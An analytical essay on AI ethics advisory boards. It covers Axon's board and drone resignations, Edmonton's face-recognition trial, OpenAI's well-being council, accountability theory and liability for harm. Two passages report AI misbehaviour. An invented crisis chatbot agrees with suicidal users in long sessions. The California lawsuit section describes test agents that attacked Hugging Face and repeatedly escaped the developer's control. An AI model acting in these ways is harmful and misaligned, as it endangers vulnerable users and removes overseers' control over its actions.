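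### Choosing and supporting members

Before looking for members, a developer should publish a list of the seats and the knowledge each one requires. It can then ask outside organisations to nominate candidates, including groups that have criticised the company. Affected people who volunteer tend to be those with the most free time and confidence. Arnstein reports that the residents who took part in Model Cities came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement was weak evidence of what the unemployed or the very poor thought. Candidates should know who else will serve before they accept. Disagreement about policy should not rule someone out, but a record of hostility towards a group that the tool affects usually should, because the board needs members of that group to speak openly.

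The company should pay patients and professors the same, because an unpaid seat costs a salaried academic very little but may cost a care worker a day's wages. It should also cover travel and childcare without making members ask, since most Model Cities residents didn't know they could claim for babysitting. A fee can reduce some people's disability benefits, so members need advice before the first payment and a choice about how they are paid.

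Affected people also need help to do the job well. Crocker and colleagues' own patient partners attended six meetings and valued the work, but found teleconferences hard to follow and had only a limited grasp of the statistics. A board can deal with much of this by sending out papers early in plain language and giving these members a technical adviser who doesn't report to the company. Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when citizens could hire and fire their own technicians and lawyers. Members who read transcripts of suicidal conversations should have access to counselling, and nobody should have to retell their worst experience to be taken seriously.

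The length of members' terms involves a trade-off that matters most for affected people. A new member may need a year to understand the product, but after six years they know the company's staff well and their experience of, say, a helpline may be out of date. A reasonable starting point would be terms of about three years, renewable once, with a few months of overlap between old and new members. Affected people should have at least two seats, so that the board still has someone who has experienced the tool's effects if one of them falls ill or the two disagree.

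## What happens when a company disregards its board

When a company rejects the advice of a board that has no veto, the members can object in private, publish their views, resign, or find allies with more power over the company. In 2022, members of Axon's AI Ethics Board pleaded with the company, rebuked it publicly and resigned within a few days, and Axon paused the project they opposed. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI seems to have relied on private objection. The company told the council it would go ahead with a plan despite its objections, but shelved the plan about two months later.

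### What members can do without a veto

Members give up the least by objecting privately, and this works best when management hasn't made up its mind. Executives can change course without admitting a mistake, and the board keeps its access. Private objection works much less well once a chief executive has announced a plan, because backing down is then public whatever the board does. Members may also struggle to tell whether management is considering their objections or ignoring them. Asking for a written answer by a fixed date would at least settle that.

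The effect of publishing a board's objections depends on timing and on whether outsiders have leverage over the company. A board may need months to agree on a report, while a chief executive can announce a product in an afternoon. A board could therefore agree in advance that any four members, for example, may publish a short dissent within two days.

Board members can also make their objections public by resigning. This is more persuasive than publishing criticism because they give up their access, their fees and their say over future products. Resignation works best when several members leave together, since a company can easily pass off a single departure as a personal matter. It also helps if outsiders can understand the reason for leaving and the company needs the good opinion of people who are paying attention.

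Board members can resign only once. While they serve, management has to consider that a bad enough decision might make them leave, which can influence many decisions. After they resign, they have nothing left to threaten, they get no more briefings, and their knowledge goes out of date. The company can also replace them with people who are less likely to leave. But management will soon learn to ignore the threat of resignation if members never intend to carry it out, so it helps if members decide early on roughly what would make them resign.

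Employees, investors, customers and regulators have power over a company that its board lacks, but each group has its own reasons for helping the board. Employees can refuse to build a product, and a company finds it hard to replace many of them at once. Investors tend to side with a board when a product would earn little compared with the trouble it could cause, but are much less likely to when it would earn a lot. Customers can refuse to buy, though a police force may want exactly the feature that the board opposes. Regulators can compel a company to act, but only within the law and usually slowly. If a board organises opposition, management may stop speaking candidly to it, and its confidentiality agreement may forbid it from contacting these groups. The groups often push in the same direction without coordination.

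### Axon follows advice on face recognition

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new AI tools for policing. The members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired it. In its first report, the board proposed a four-step process for weighing a product's benefits against its drawbacks and reached the preliminary conclusion that face recognition was too unreliable for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted this in 2019. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Smith said that, consistent with the board's recommendation, Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

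Axon's board probably deserves less credit for this than it usually gets. Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reports that Smith, the chief executive, said the technology wasn't accurate enough to guide police decisions on an earnings call in August 2018, months before the board's report. Still, Axon was reportedly considering real-time face recognition that year. The board may have turned Smith's opinion into a public commitment, which is harder to drop quietly.

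Members also point to less famous successes. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they write that Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting social media data, promoted legislation to control licence plate readers, and created a Community Advisory Coalition after the board insisted that Axon's real customer was the community, not the police. Friedman founded the Policing Project, so this is the board's own account.

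### Axon announces Taser drones for schools

More than a year before the board broke up, Axon told it about a plan to put Tasers on drones. Police would use such a drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), members worried that police would misuse the drones and use force more often, particularly in already heavily policed communities. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. The members knew Axon might run the pilot anyway, so they also specified the controls it would need. They had just begun work on a public report.

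Later that month a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than ten days after the shooting, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones that schools and other venues could install in advance, like sprinklers. Cameras around these venues would stream in real time. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, Friedman recalls begging Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required.

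In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith said he went public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He thought a drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the tragedy. Friedman replied that even on Axon's best timeline no drone would be ready for a couple of years, so no emergency justified bypassing the board. Friedman has the stronger argument. Smith is right that the public should debate armed drones in schools, but Axon could have consulted the board first and had the same debate a few weeks later.

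On 6 June, nine of the board's members resigned (it had 13 according to the Policing Project's press release, 12 according to The Markup). Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had either supported it or not voted, which suggests that they were objecting to more than the drone. In their statement, the nine say that they had always understood their role as advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that Axon had broken its promise to consult them when it announced something much more sweeping than the pilot.

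Axon paused the project the same day. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, and that the response had helped the company better understand the issues. He called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

Axon paused quickly, but it lost little by doing so because it had no product to withdraw. By April 2023, according to The Markup, Axon was again describing "less-lethal robotic payloads" as a long-term opportunity. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots. That September, a spokesperson said Axon was still exploring the concept but had nothing for sale.

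The former members kept publishing, and in a January 2023 report they called for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and a human decision before any drone used force. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a charity, sought investors' support for a shareholder proposal to stop developing the drones. Axon responded that, by its own analysis, police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. A board with access could have demanded to see how Axon arrived at that figure and asked whether it meant that anyone would have survived.

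In September 2022 Axon replaced both the board and the community coalition with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice president leads the council, which the company describes as independent. A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. The resignations slowed one product but gave Axon the chance to build a weaker board.

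### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Alberta, announced the world's first test of Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a trial with up to 50 officers from 3 December to the end of the month. The software ran whenever a camera was actively recording, but officers received no alerts on duty. Specially trained colleagues checked the possible matches later.

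According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, one watch list held 6,341 people police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and another held 724 people with serious warrants. The system captured everyone within about 13 feet of an officer, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, and police said they would delete images that matched nobody on the lists.

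Smith said Axon had stopped in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, and that the technology had since become significantly more accurate. He described the trial as early field research, and argued that testing outside the United States would provide independent insights and strengthen oversight. Axon (2025) said it chose Edmonton because the police there were a long-standing partner with experience of face recognition. Friedman was unconvinced, and thought Axon had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead". He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and local legislators to deliberate before any police force used the technology.

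The trial doesn't plainly contradict the board's 2019 advice, which was based on the technology being unreliable at the time. If face recognition has improved enough, Axon could reasonably return to it, but the old board was no longer there to judge whether it had. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can make these systems less accurate for darker-skinned people. Better accuracy also wouldn't satisfy the digital rights group EFF, which wants police to keep face recognition off body cameras altogether, partly because officers could use it to identify people at a protest, and a more accurate system would make that easier.

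Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected to how the trial began. Provincial law requires public bodies to prepare a privacy impact assessment, an analysis of a project's risks to people's personal information, and in certain cases to send it to the commissioner. The police said in a press release timed at 9:45 a.m. that they had submitted one. McLeod's office said the assessment arrived that afternoon, according to the Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The cameras went live the next day.

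According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, McLeod said the law has no exception for pilots, so the trial had to go through the same assessment process as any other project. The police replied that the regulations require only the "submission" of an assessment and don't oblige them to wait for feedback.

The police seem to be right that they didn't need formal approval. The Alberta OIPC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Process Update* (2026), from McLeod's office, explains that since October 2024 the office has sent back comments and recommendations instead of accepting or rejecting assessments. The update says health bodies must submit their assessments before they implement a new system, but it mentions no such deadline for other public bodies. But the Alberta OIPC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) Template and Completion Guide (POPA)* defines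 a project as something a public body "plans to implement", which suggests that the assessment should come first. Whatever the regulations allow, sending the assessment the day before the cameras went live made the review nearly useless.

Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian overseer, had reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objection to a test of the concept. The police presumably had time to send McLeod the assessment that autumn.

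The trial finished before the review did, as McLeod's office had warned it might. A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, though it is unclear whether they got them. The review was still going on in mid-April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and no outcome appears to have become public since. The chair of the police commission said the force would report on the trial before doing anything further.

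In November 2026 the governing party's majority on a committee of Alberta's legislature voted to look for a new privacy commissioner, although McLeod had applied for a second term. Farrell (2026) reports in *Alberta to begin search for new privacy commissioner* that the committee's chair didn't go into detail about the reasons, and connecting the vote with Edmonton would be speculation. But the vote shows that regulators can lose their jobs too. A board that hopes for a regulator's help needs a regulator with the time, powers and job security to provide it.

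### OpenAI's council and erotic chat

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The eight members included specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, for instance about the wording of the alert sent to parents when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that the council would advise it, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, while OpenAI remained responsible for its decisions. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but did not promise the council a right to publish or a response to its advice.

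Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council probably had little say in the announcement either. It had met only once, to introduce the advisers to the teams working on the products, according to *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

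OpenAI briefed the council on its plan to allow erotic chat in January 2026, and the members reportedly opposed it unanimously. They argued that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". But the company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

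The concern about minors was well founded. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI's system for estimating age at one point classified about 12 percent of underage users as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that error rate about 12 million could have opened erotic chats, though many wouldn't have tried. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system is completely foolproof, which may be true but doesn't change that estimate.

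OpenAI delayed the launch again at the start of March, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons besides the council. Engineers had struggled to get models to write erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside" while it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before deciding.

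By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement listed six council members instead of eight, though it still carried its original date. One of the missing names is Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology. *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, lists Stanford and Oxford among the original eight members' institutions, and neither university appears in the shorter list. OpenAI gives no reason on the page, and no public explanation from the two former members has come to light. They may have resigned over erotic chat, but they may equally have taken other jobs or run out of time. If they did leave in protest, they lost most of the influence a resignation can have by leaving quietly.

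### What would show that a board caused a decision

A board caused a decision if the company would have decided differently without the board. Nobody can observe this directly, but the best evidence would be a company dropping a written plan soon after its board objected, while nobody else with any power was complaining. Other useful evidence would be a new plan that matches details only the board had asked for, or insiders with no reason to flatter the board saying that it changed their minds.

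A halt that staff and investors also wanted fails the most important part of this test. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a halt was already 80 percent because of technical faults and pressure from employees and investors, and that the council's objection raised it to 90 percent. If the objection could never have made a halt less likely, the chance that the council made the difference, given that OpenAI did halt, is (90 − 80) / 90, or about 11 percent. If the chance without the council had been only 20 percent, the result would be (90 − 20) / 90, or about 78 percent. In both cases, an outsider sees the council object and the company stop.

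The council may also have influenced OpenAI indirectly. Investors, for example, may have become nervous because they heard what the council had said, in which case some of their influence came from the council. Dated emails or memos could show this, but none are public. The sequence of events doesn't settle the matter either. The council objected in January, OpenAI kept working on the feature, and the delay in early March came before news coverage of the council's objection. The best evidence of the council's influence is OpenAI's promise to study emotional attachment, which was the council's main worry and had little to do with the investors' complaint. But this evidence is weak because the lawsuits raised similar concerns.

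Axon's pause in 2022 is stronger evidence that resignations can influence a company. It came four days after Axon announced its plans for armed drones, on the same day as the board resignations. The plans had also drawn public criticism, and Smith credited the wider discussion, but Axon would probably not have stopped so quickly if the board had stayed. However, the resignations caused only a pause, and the company remained interested in armed drones.

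The evidence that the board influenced Axon is weaker for face recognition in 2019. Smith had expressed the same doubts before the board reported, and civil liberties groups were pressing the whole industry. Motorola Solutions, a rival that Axon's board did not advise, says it has also chosen not to use face recognition on body cameras for proactive identification. Axon's return to the technology fits both the view that the board had been holding the company back and Smith's claim that the technology got better.

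Axon's withdrawal of the social media tool is perhaps the best candidate for a decision that its board caused, although it attracted the least attention. The board objected to the new product and the company withdrew it, with no sign of a public campaign. The only account comes from the board members themselves. If boards are most effective out of public view, their best work will often be the hardest to prove, so they have good reason to keep dated records of their advice and publish them later.

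### Staying on a board or leaving it

Board members have reasons to stay after a company ignores their advice. The ignored recommendation may be one of dozens, and the members can still improve the next product. They also learn things that no outsider can. Axon's members wrote that serving gave them an unparalleled view of what the makers of police technology were thinking of building, and that they could use it to warn the public and legislators. If members leave, the company chooses their replacements, and Axon's replacement council is good evidence that this is a reason to worry.

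The case for leaving is that a company can keep benefiting from members' reputations while ignoring their advice. Customers may assume that a well-known civil rights lawyer on the board has approved a product that the lawyer opposed. Staying after a serious breach also shows management that breaches have no consequences, so the company has less reason to listen next time. Members' inside access also becomes less valuable if the company stops showing them its plans before announcing them.

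A sensible test for whether board members should resign is whether the company still consults them before it decides. Advisers should expect to lose some arguments, and members who resigned after every defeat would soon have no influence. But if the company stops consulting them, they no longer have an advisory role in practice. By this test Axon's members were right to leave, even though their successors had less independence. Their resignation still had a real downside. Had they stayed, they would have been unlikely to stop the Edmonton trial, but they might have obtained Axon's accuracy tests and published their own assessment of them.

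OpenAI's council is a harder case because the company consulted it too late for the advice to shape the decision, but before the product reached anyone. It was reasonable for members to stay on in January, because they could still hope to stop the launch or make it safer, and a public resignation would have been most effective in the last weeks before release. If OpenAI had launched over a unanimous objection, staying would have been much harder to justify.

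A board can also split, with some members resigning to draw attention and others staying to keep access. This didn't work at Axon, where three or four members stayed and the company replaced the whole board within about three months. Members who stay can also make the company's position look more respectable than it is. Meta's Oversight Board avoided this problem in 2025 because its members, who stayed despite calls to resign, had a right to criticise the company publicly. Other boards could negotiate a narrower right before anyone joins, to let any member say publicly that the company announced a product without consulting them. Members could then expose a broken promise without resigning.

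## Who answers for the tool

When a company overrules its board and the product then hurts someone, everyone involved can plausibly say that someone else made the decision. Mark Bovens's definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) makes such claims easier to check. He defines it as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must tell another, the forum, what it did and defend its reasons. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and a bad verdict may have consequences for the actor. Bovens was writing about European Union officials who answer to parliaments, courts and auditors, but the definition works for companies too.

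Accountability in this sense happens in stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why. The forum questions the actor and can challenge either the information or the conduct. It then passes judgement, and consequences may follow, though Bovens requires only that they are possible. They can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman usually can't force an agency to change, for example, but parliament can put pressure on the minister after reading the ombudsman's report.

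Much of what companies call accountability doesn't meet this definition. A company that publishes its test results is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific body examines the results and can question the company about them. Consultation doesn't count either, because Bovens treats accountability as happening after the fact. A board could therefore do its most useful work before a launch without making the company accountable.

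### Whether boards hold developers to account, and who holds boards to account

OpenAI consults its Expert Council but isn't accountable to it. The company's announcement doesn't commit it to justifying its decisions to the members afterwards, and provides for no consequence if they are dissatisfied. Meta is accountable to its Oversight Board for decisions on individual posts, because the board reviews what Meta has already done and can reverse it. Meta is less accountable to the board for policy, since the only consequence of a bad answer is criticism. In the West Midlands, police staff explained their projects to the ethics committee in advance, but members often couldn't find out what happened later. A developer could fix that with little effort by returning to its board six months after each launch with a record of incidents and an explanation of any advice it had refused.

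Most boards answer mainly to the company that appointed them. This is circular, because the company explains itself to board members who depend on it for their seats. Boards that publish also face journalists and campaigners, and a member nominated by a patients' group may have to report back to that group. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which an actor answers to several forums that apply different criteria. A company may judge its board by how practical the advice is, while campaigners judge it by how often the board says no. People harmed by bad advice usually have no way to make the members explain it, though residents of the West Midlands can vote against the commissioner who chooses most of the committee.

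Making a board more accountable can make it less independent, since members who could lose their seats over unpopular advice will be tempted to give popular advice. Courts partly solve this problem. In most democracies a judge can't be dismissed over a ruling, but has to publish the reasons for it, and a higher court can overturn it. A board could also publish its reasons and votes, and answer questions from affected people in public once a year, without anyone having the power to remove a member for an opinion.

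### Cause, blame and liability

Being accountable for harm is different from causing it, deserving blame for it, or owing damages. Suppose a pharmacist gives a patient a bottle that the factory mislabelled, and the patient is poisoned. The pharmacist helped cause the poisoning but isn't to blame if nobody could have spotted the mistake. The factory may have to pay damages even if everyone there was careful, because product liability law often doesn't require fault. A health minister who had no part in the poisoning may still be accountable to parliament and have to explain it. An adviser who noticed the wrong labels but kept quiet to protect a consulting fee would deserve moral blame, but might not legally owe anything.

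Blame is especially hard to assign in large organisations. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) calls this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, he argues, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group, and he thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted voluntarily. People who want to avoid blame can dispute either point. An engineer might say that a colleague would have shipped the product anyway, or that nobody had told the engineering team about the danger.

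Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that can arise when several people's actions combine to produce a harm. In a responsibility void, none of them is responsible for it. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Fragmentation is probably much more common than voids in AI companies. One manager may be responsible for skipping a test and another for hiding the gap from customers, though neither is responsible for the whole disaster.

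Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual in proportion to their own contribution. Holding the organisation to account is easiest for outsiders, who can't see who handled a decision, and it usually gives victims the best chance of compensation. But a fine can fall on shareholders while the manager who ignored a warning gets promoted. The individual approach is fairer, but it requires internal records that companies are reluctant to release.

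### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the wrong person for a failure because that person is the easiest to see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined several accidents in automated systems, along with the press coverage, and found that people may attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over the system. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers who work in industry. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software controls almost everything it does.

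A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can work and why blaming the operator isn't always unfair. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault, but Uber had relied on one bored person to catch its software's mistakes.

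A reasonable test is whether the operator had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. By this test, the Kentucky detective who allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone wasn't a crumple zone, because department policy required officers to confirm matches by other means. An officer whose screen showed a match as a confirmed identity, with no mention of its error rate, would have a much better excuse.

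### A crisis chatbot gives dangerous advice

In an invented case, a company builds a chatbot for people in suicidal crisis, and a helpline runs it at night, when it has too few volunteers. In March the company's advisory board writes to the head of product. Its members have seen tests in which the chatbot, after about half an hour, starts agreeing with users who say their families would be better off without them. They recommend passing every conversation to a human after 30 minutes. The head of product refuses, because helplines buy the chatbot to save on staff, and tells the helpline only that performance may vary in long sessions. In June a woman talks to the chatbot for two hours. It agrees that she is a burden, and she attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries.

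| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the chatbot replies, and what customers learn about it | The test results and the board's warning | Limited conversations, delayed the sale, or passed on the warning |
| Directors | Budgets, senior managers, and which reports they receive | One line in a quarterly report | Asked for the results and ordered a delay |
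| Deployer (the helpline) | Whether and when to use the chatbot, and how many staff to have on duty | A vague note about long sessions | Run its own long tests, or set a time limit |
| Clinician on duty | The few conversations they had time to read | Nothing about the warning | Stepped in, if they had seen this conversation |
| Adviser | The wording of the warning, and whom to send it to | The danger, but not what the company did about it | Demanded a written answer, or written to the directors |

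The developer is in the worst position because it had the most control, knew the most, and could have prevented the harm at a modest cost. In an American court, the woman could argue that the developer failed to warn the helpline, that its product was defective, or that it was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm.

In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive would probably make her claim easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so an older chatbot may stay under the previous rules until its developer substantially changes it. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The woman would have to prove the defect, her injury, and the link between them. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.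 Once her claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. A company can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but that defence would almost certainly fail here because of the board's letter.

One serious doubt about applying the directive to chatbots is that its preamble says information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's reply is also information. That argument seems weak, because the chatbot's software itself produces the dangerous reply, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's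 mistake. But courts will have to decide, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The directors' main legal risk comes from their own shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, like many American companies, are Delaware corporations. Since a 1996 decision called *Caremark*, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Food safety was the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream, yet the directors had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. By the same reasoning, the directors of a company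 whose main product talks to suicidal people should have a reliable way to hear about dangerous replies.

In the invented case, it would be hard to prove from one line in a quarterly report that the directors knowingly ignored the danger. A letter from the advisory board to the directors would be much stronger evidence. Even then, Delaware courts have mostly enforced this duty when a company broke the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf, so any money would go to the company, not the injured woman. She would be no better off if the developer were a public benefit corporation, because under Delaware law the public purpose doesn't create a duty to the outsiders whom the company affects.

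The helpline probably owes its callers reasonable care, because it offered to help them. It deserves some of the blame because it gave suicidal people an unfamiliar tool without trying a single long conversation, though it can fairly say that the developer hid the problem. If it had put its own name on the chatbot, the EU directive would treat it as a manufacturer too. Its contract with the developer may settle who finally pays, and a small charity could easily have signed a promise to cover the developer's losses without realising what that might cost.

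The clinician is the likely crumple zone. If the chatbot holds 3,000 conversations a night and each takes three minutes to read, a clinician can read 160 of them in an eight-hour shift, or about 5 percent. Yet the clinician is the only person in the case with a licence to lose, and the helpline probably advertises in its brochure that a qualified professional supervises the service. Bovens notes that disciplinary tribunals try to establish how far an individual's own performance met professional standards. That should protect a clinician who had no realistic chance of seeing the conversation, but it might not protect one who knew the arrangement was unsafe and agreed to supervise it anyway.

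The advisers have the best record, but they sent only one letter, to a manager who had a commercial reason to ignore it, and then did nothing for three months. They probably owe the woman nothing in law, because a company's advisers don't usually have a legal duty to its customers. But American courts can hold someone liable who takes on work meant to protect other people and does it carelessly. In 1996 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members and had not recommended a screening test that might have kept HIV out of a patient's transfusion. That case suggests that advisers take a bigger legal risk by carelessly reassuring a company than by warning it.

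Advisers can also be sued without being found liable. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, his family sued the people who ran the trial and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who had advised the researchers. The family later dropped the claim against Caplan. Defending even a weak claim can be expensive, so before joining a board, members should ask the company to cover their legal costs and insure them, and make sure this protection continues after they resign.

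### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

American courts are now considering many of these issues. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son and coached him. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that in a similar case against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. That early ruling didn't decide whether Character.AI had caused the death in that case.

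More private suits followed. One from that November, quoted in Fortune (2025), blames a death on OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from the epilepsy drug that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents call this practising medicine without a licence. If courts accepted that argument, the legal standard for developers would move closer to the one for clinicians.

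On 14 October 2026 eight states also filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the suits are better treated as one legal theory than as eight independent judgements. The states want courts to impose penalties and order changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

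Most of these plaintiffs want to hold the organisation to account. Florida, which sued in June 2026, also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit names five OpenAI companies alongside him and that its claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. Suing a chief executive makes it harder for him to treat damages as a business expense, but Florida will presumably have to show what Altman himself knew and did.

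California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a cyberattack, not what ChatGPT tells its users. That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and too little monitoring. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California wants binding orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation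 from each defendant. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

### Whether a warning can prove that a company knew

A board's written warning can be strong evidence against the company that received it. American courts generally don't accept a statement made outside court as proof that it is true, but a letter can still show that the company was warned, which is often what the plaintiff needs. Knowledge helps prove that a harm was foreseeable and can greatly increase the damages. In California, a jury can add punitive damages if a company consciously disregarded people's safety, but the plaintiff must normally connect that disregard to an officer, a director or a senior manager. A letter to the chief executive is therefore much more useful to a future plaintiff than one to a junior engineer.

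California's complaint uses warnings this way, though none in its opening pages come from an advisory board. The state notes that OpenAI itself had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control of AI, and says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* similarly accuses the company of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside. Courts have yet to decide how much these warnings prove. A general prediction that AI will help hackers is much weaker evidence than a letter about a specific fault in a specific test.

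Company lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to ask for a board's advice. In the invented case, a developer with no board would have no letter in its files. Careful companies have reason to worry too. Suppose a board issues 50 warnings a year and the company, after careful thought, declines to act on ten. If each of those ten has an independent 5 percent chance of turning out to be right, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. A jury could then see a letter that looks damning in hindsight, even though all ten decisions were reasonable. It is hard to know how often this fear stops companies from setting up boards, because a company that never asks leaves little evidence of its reasons.

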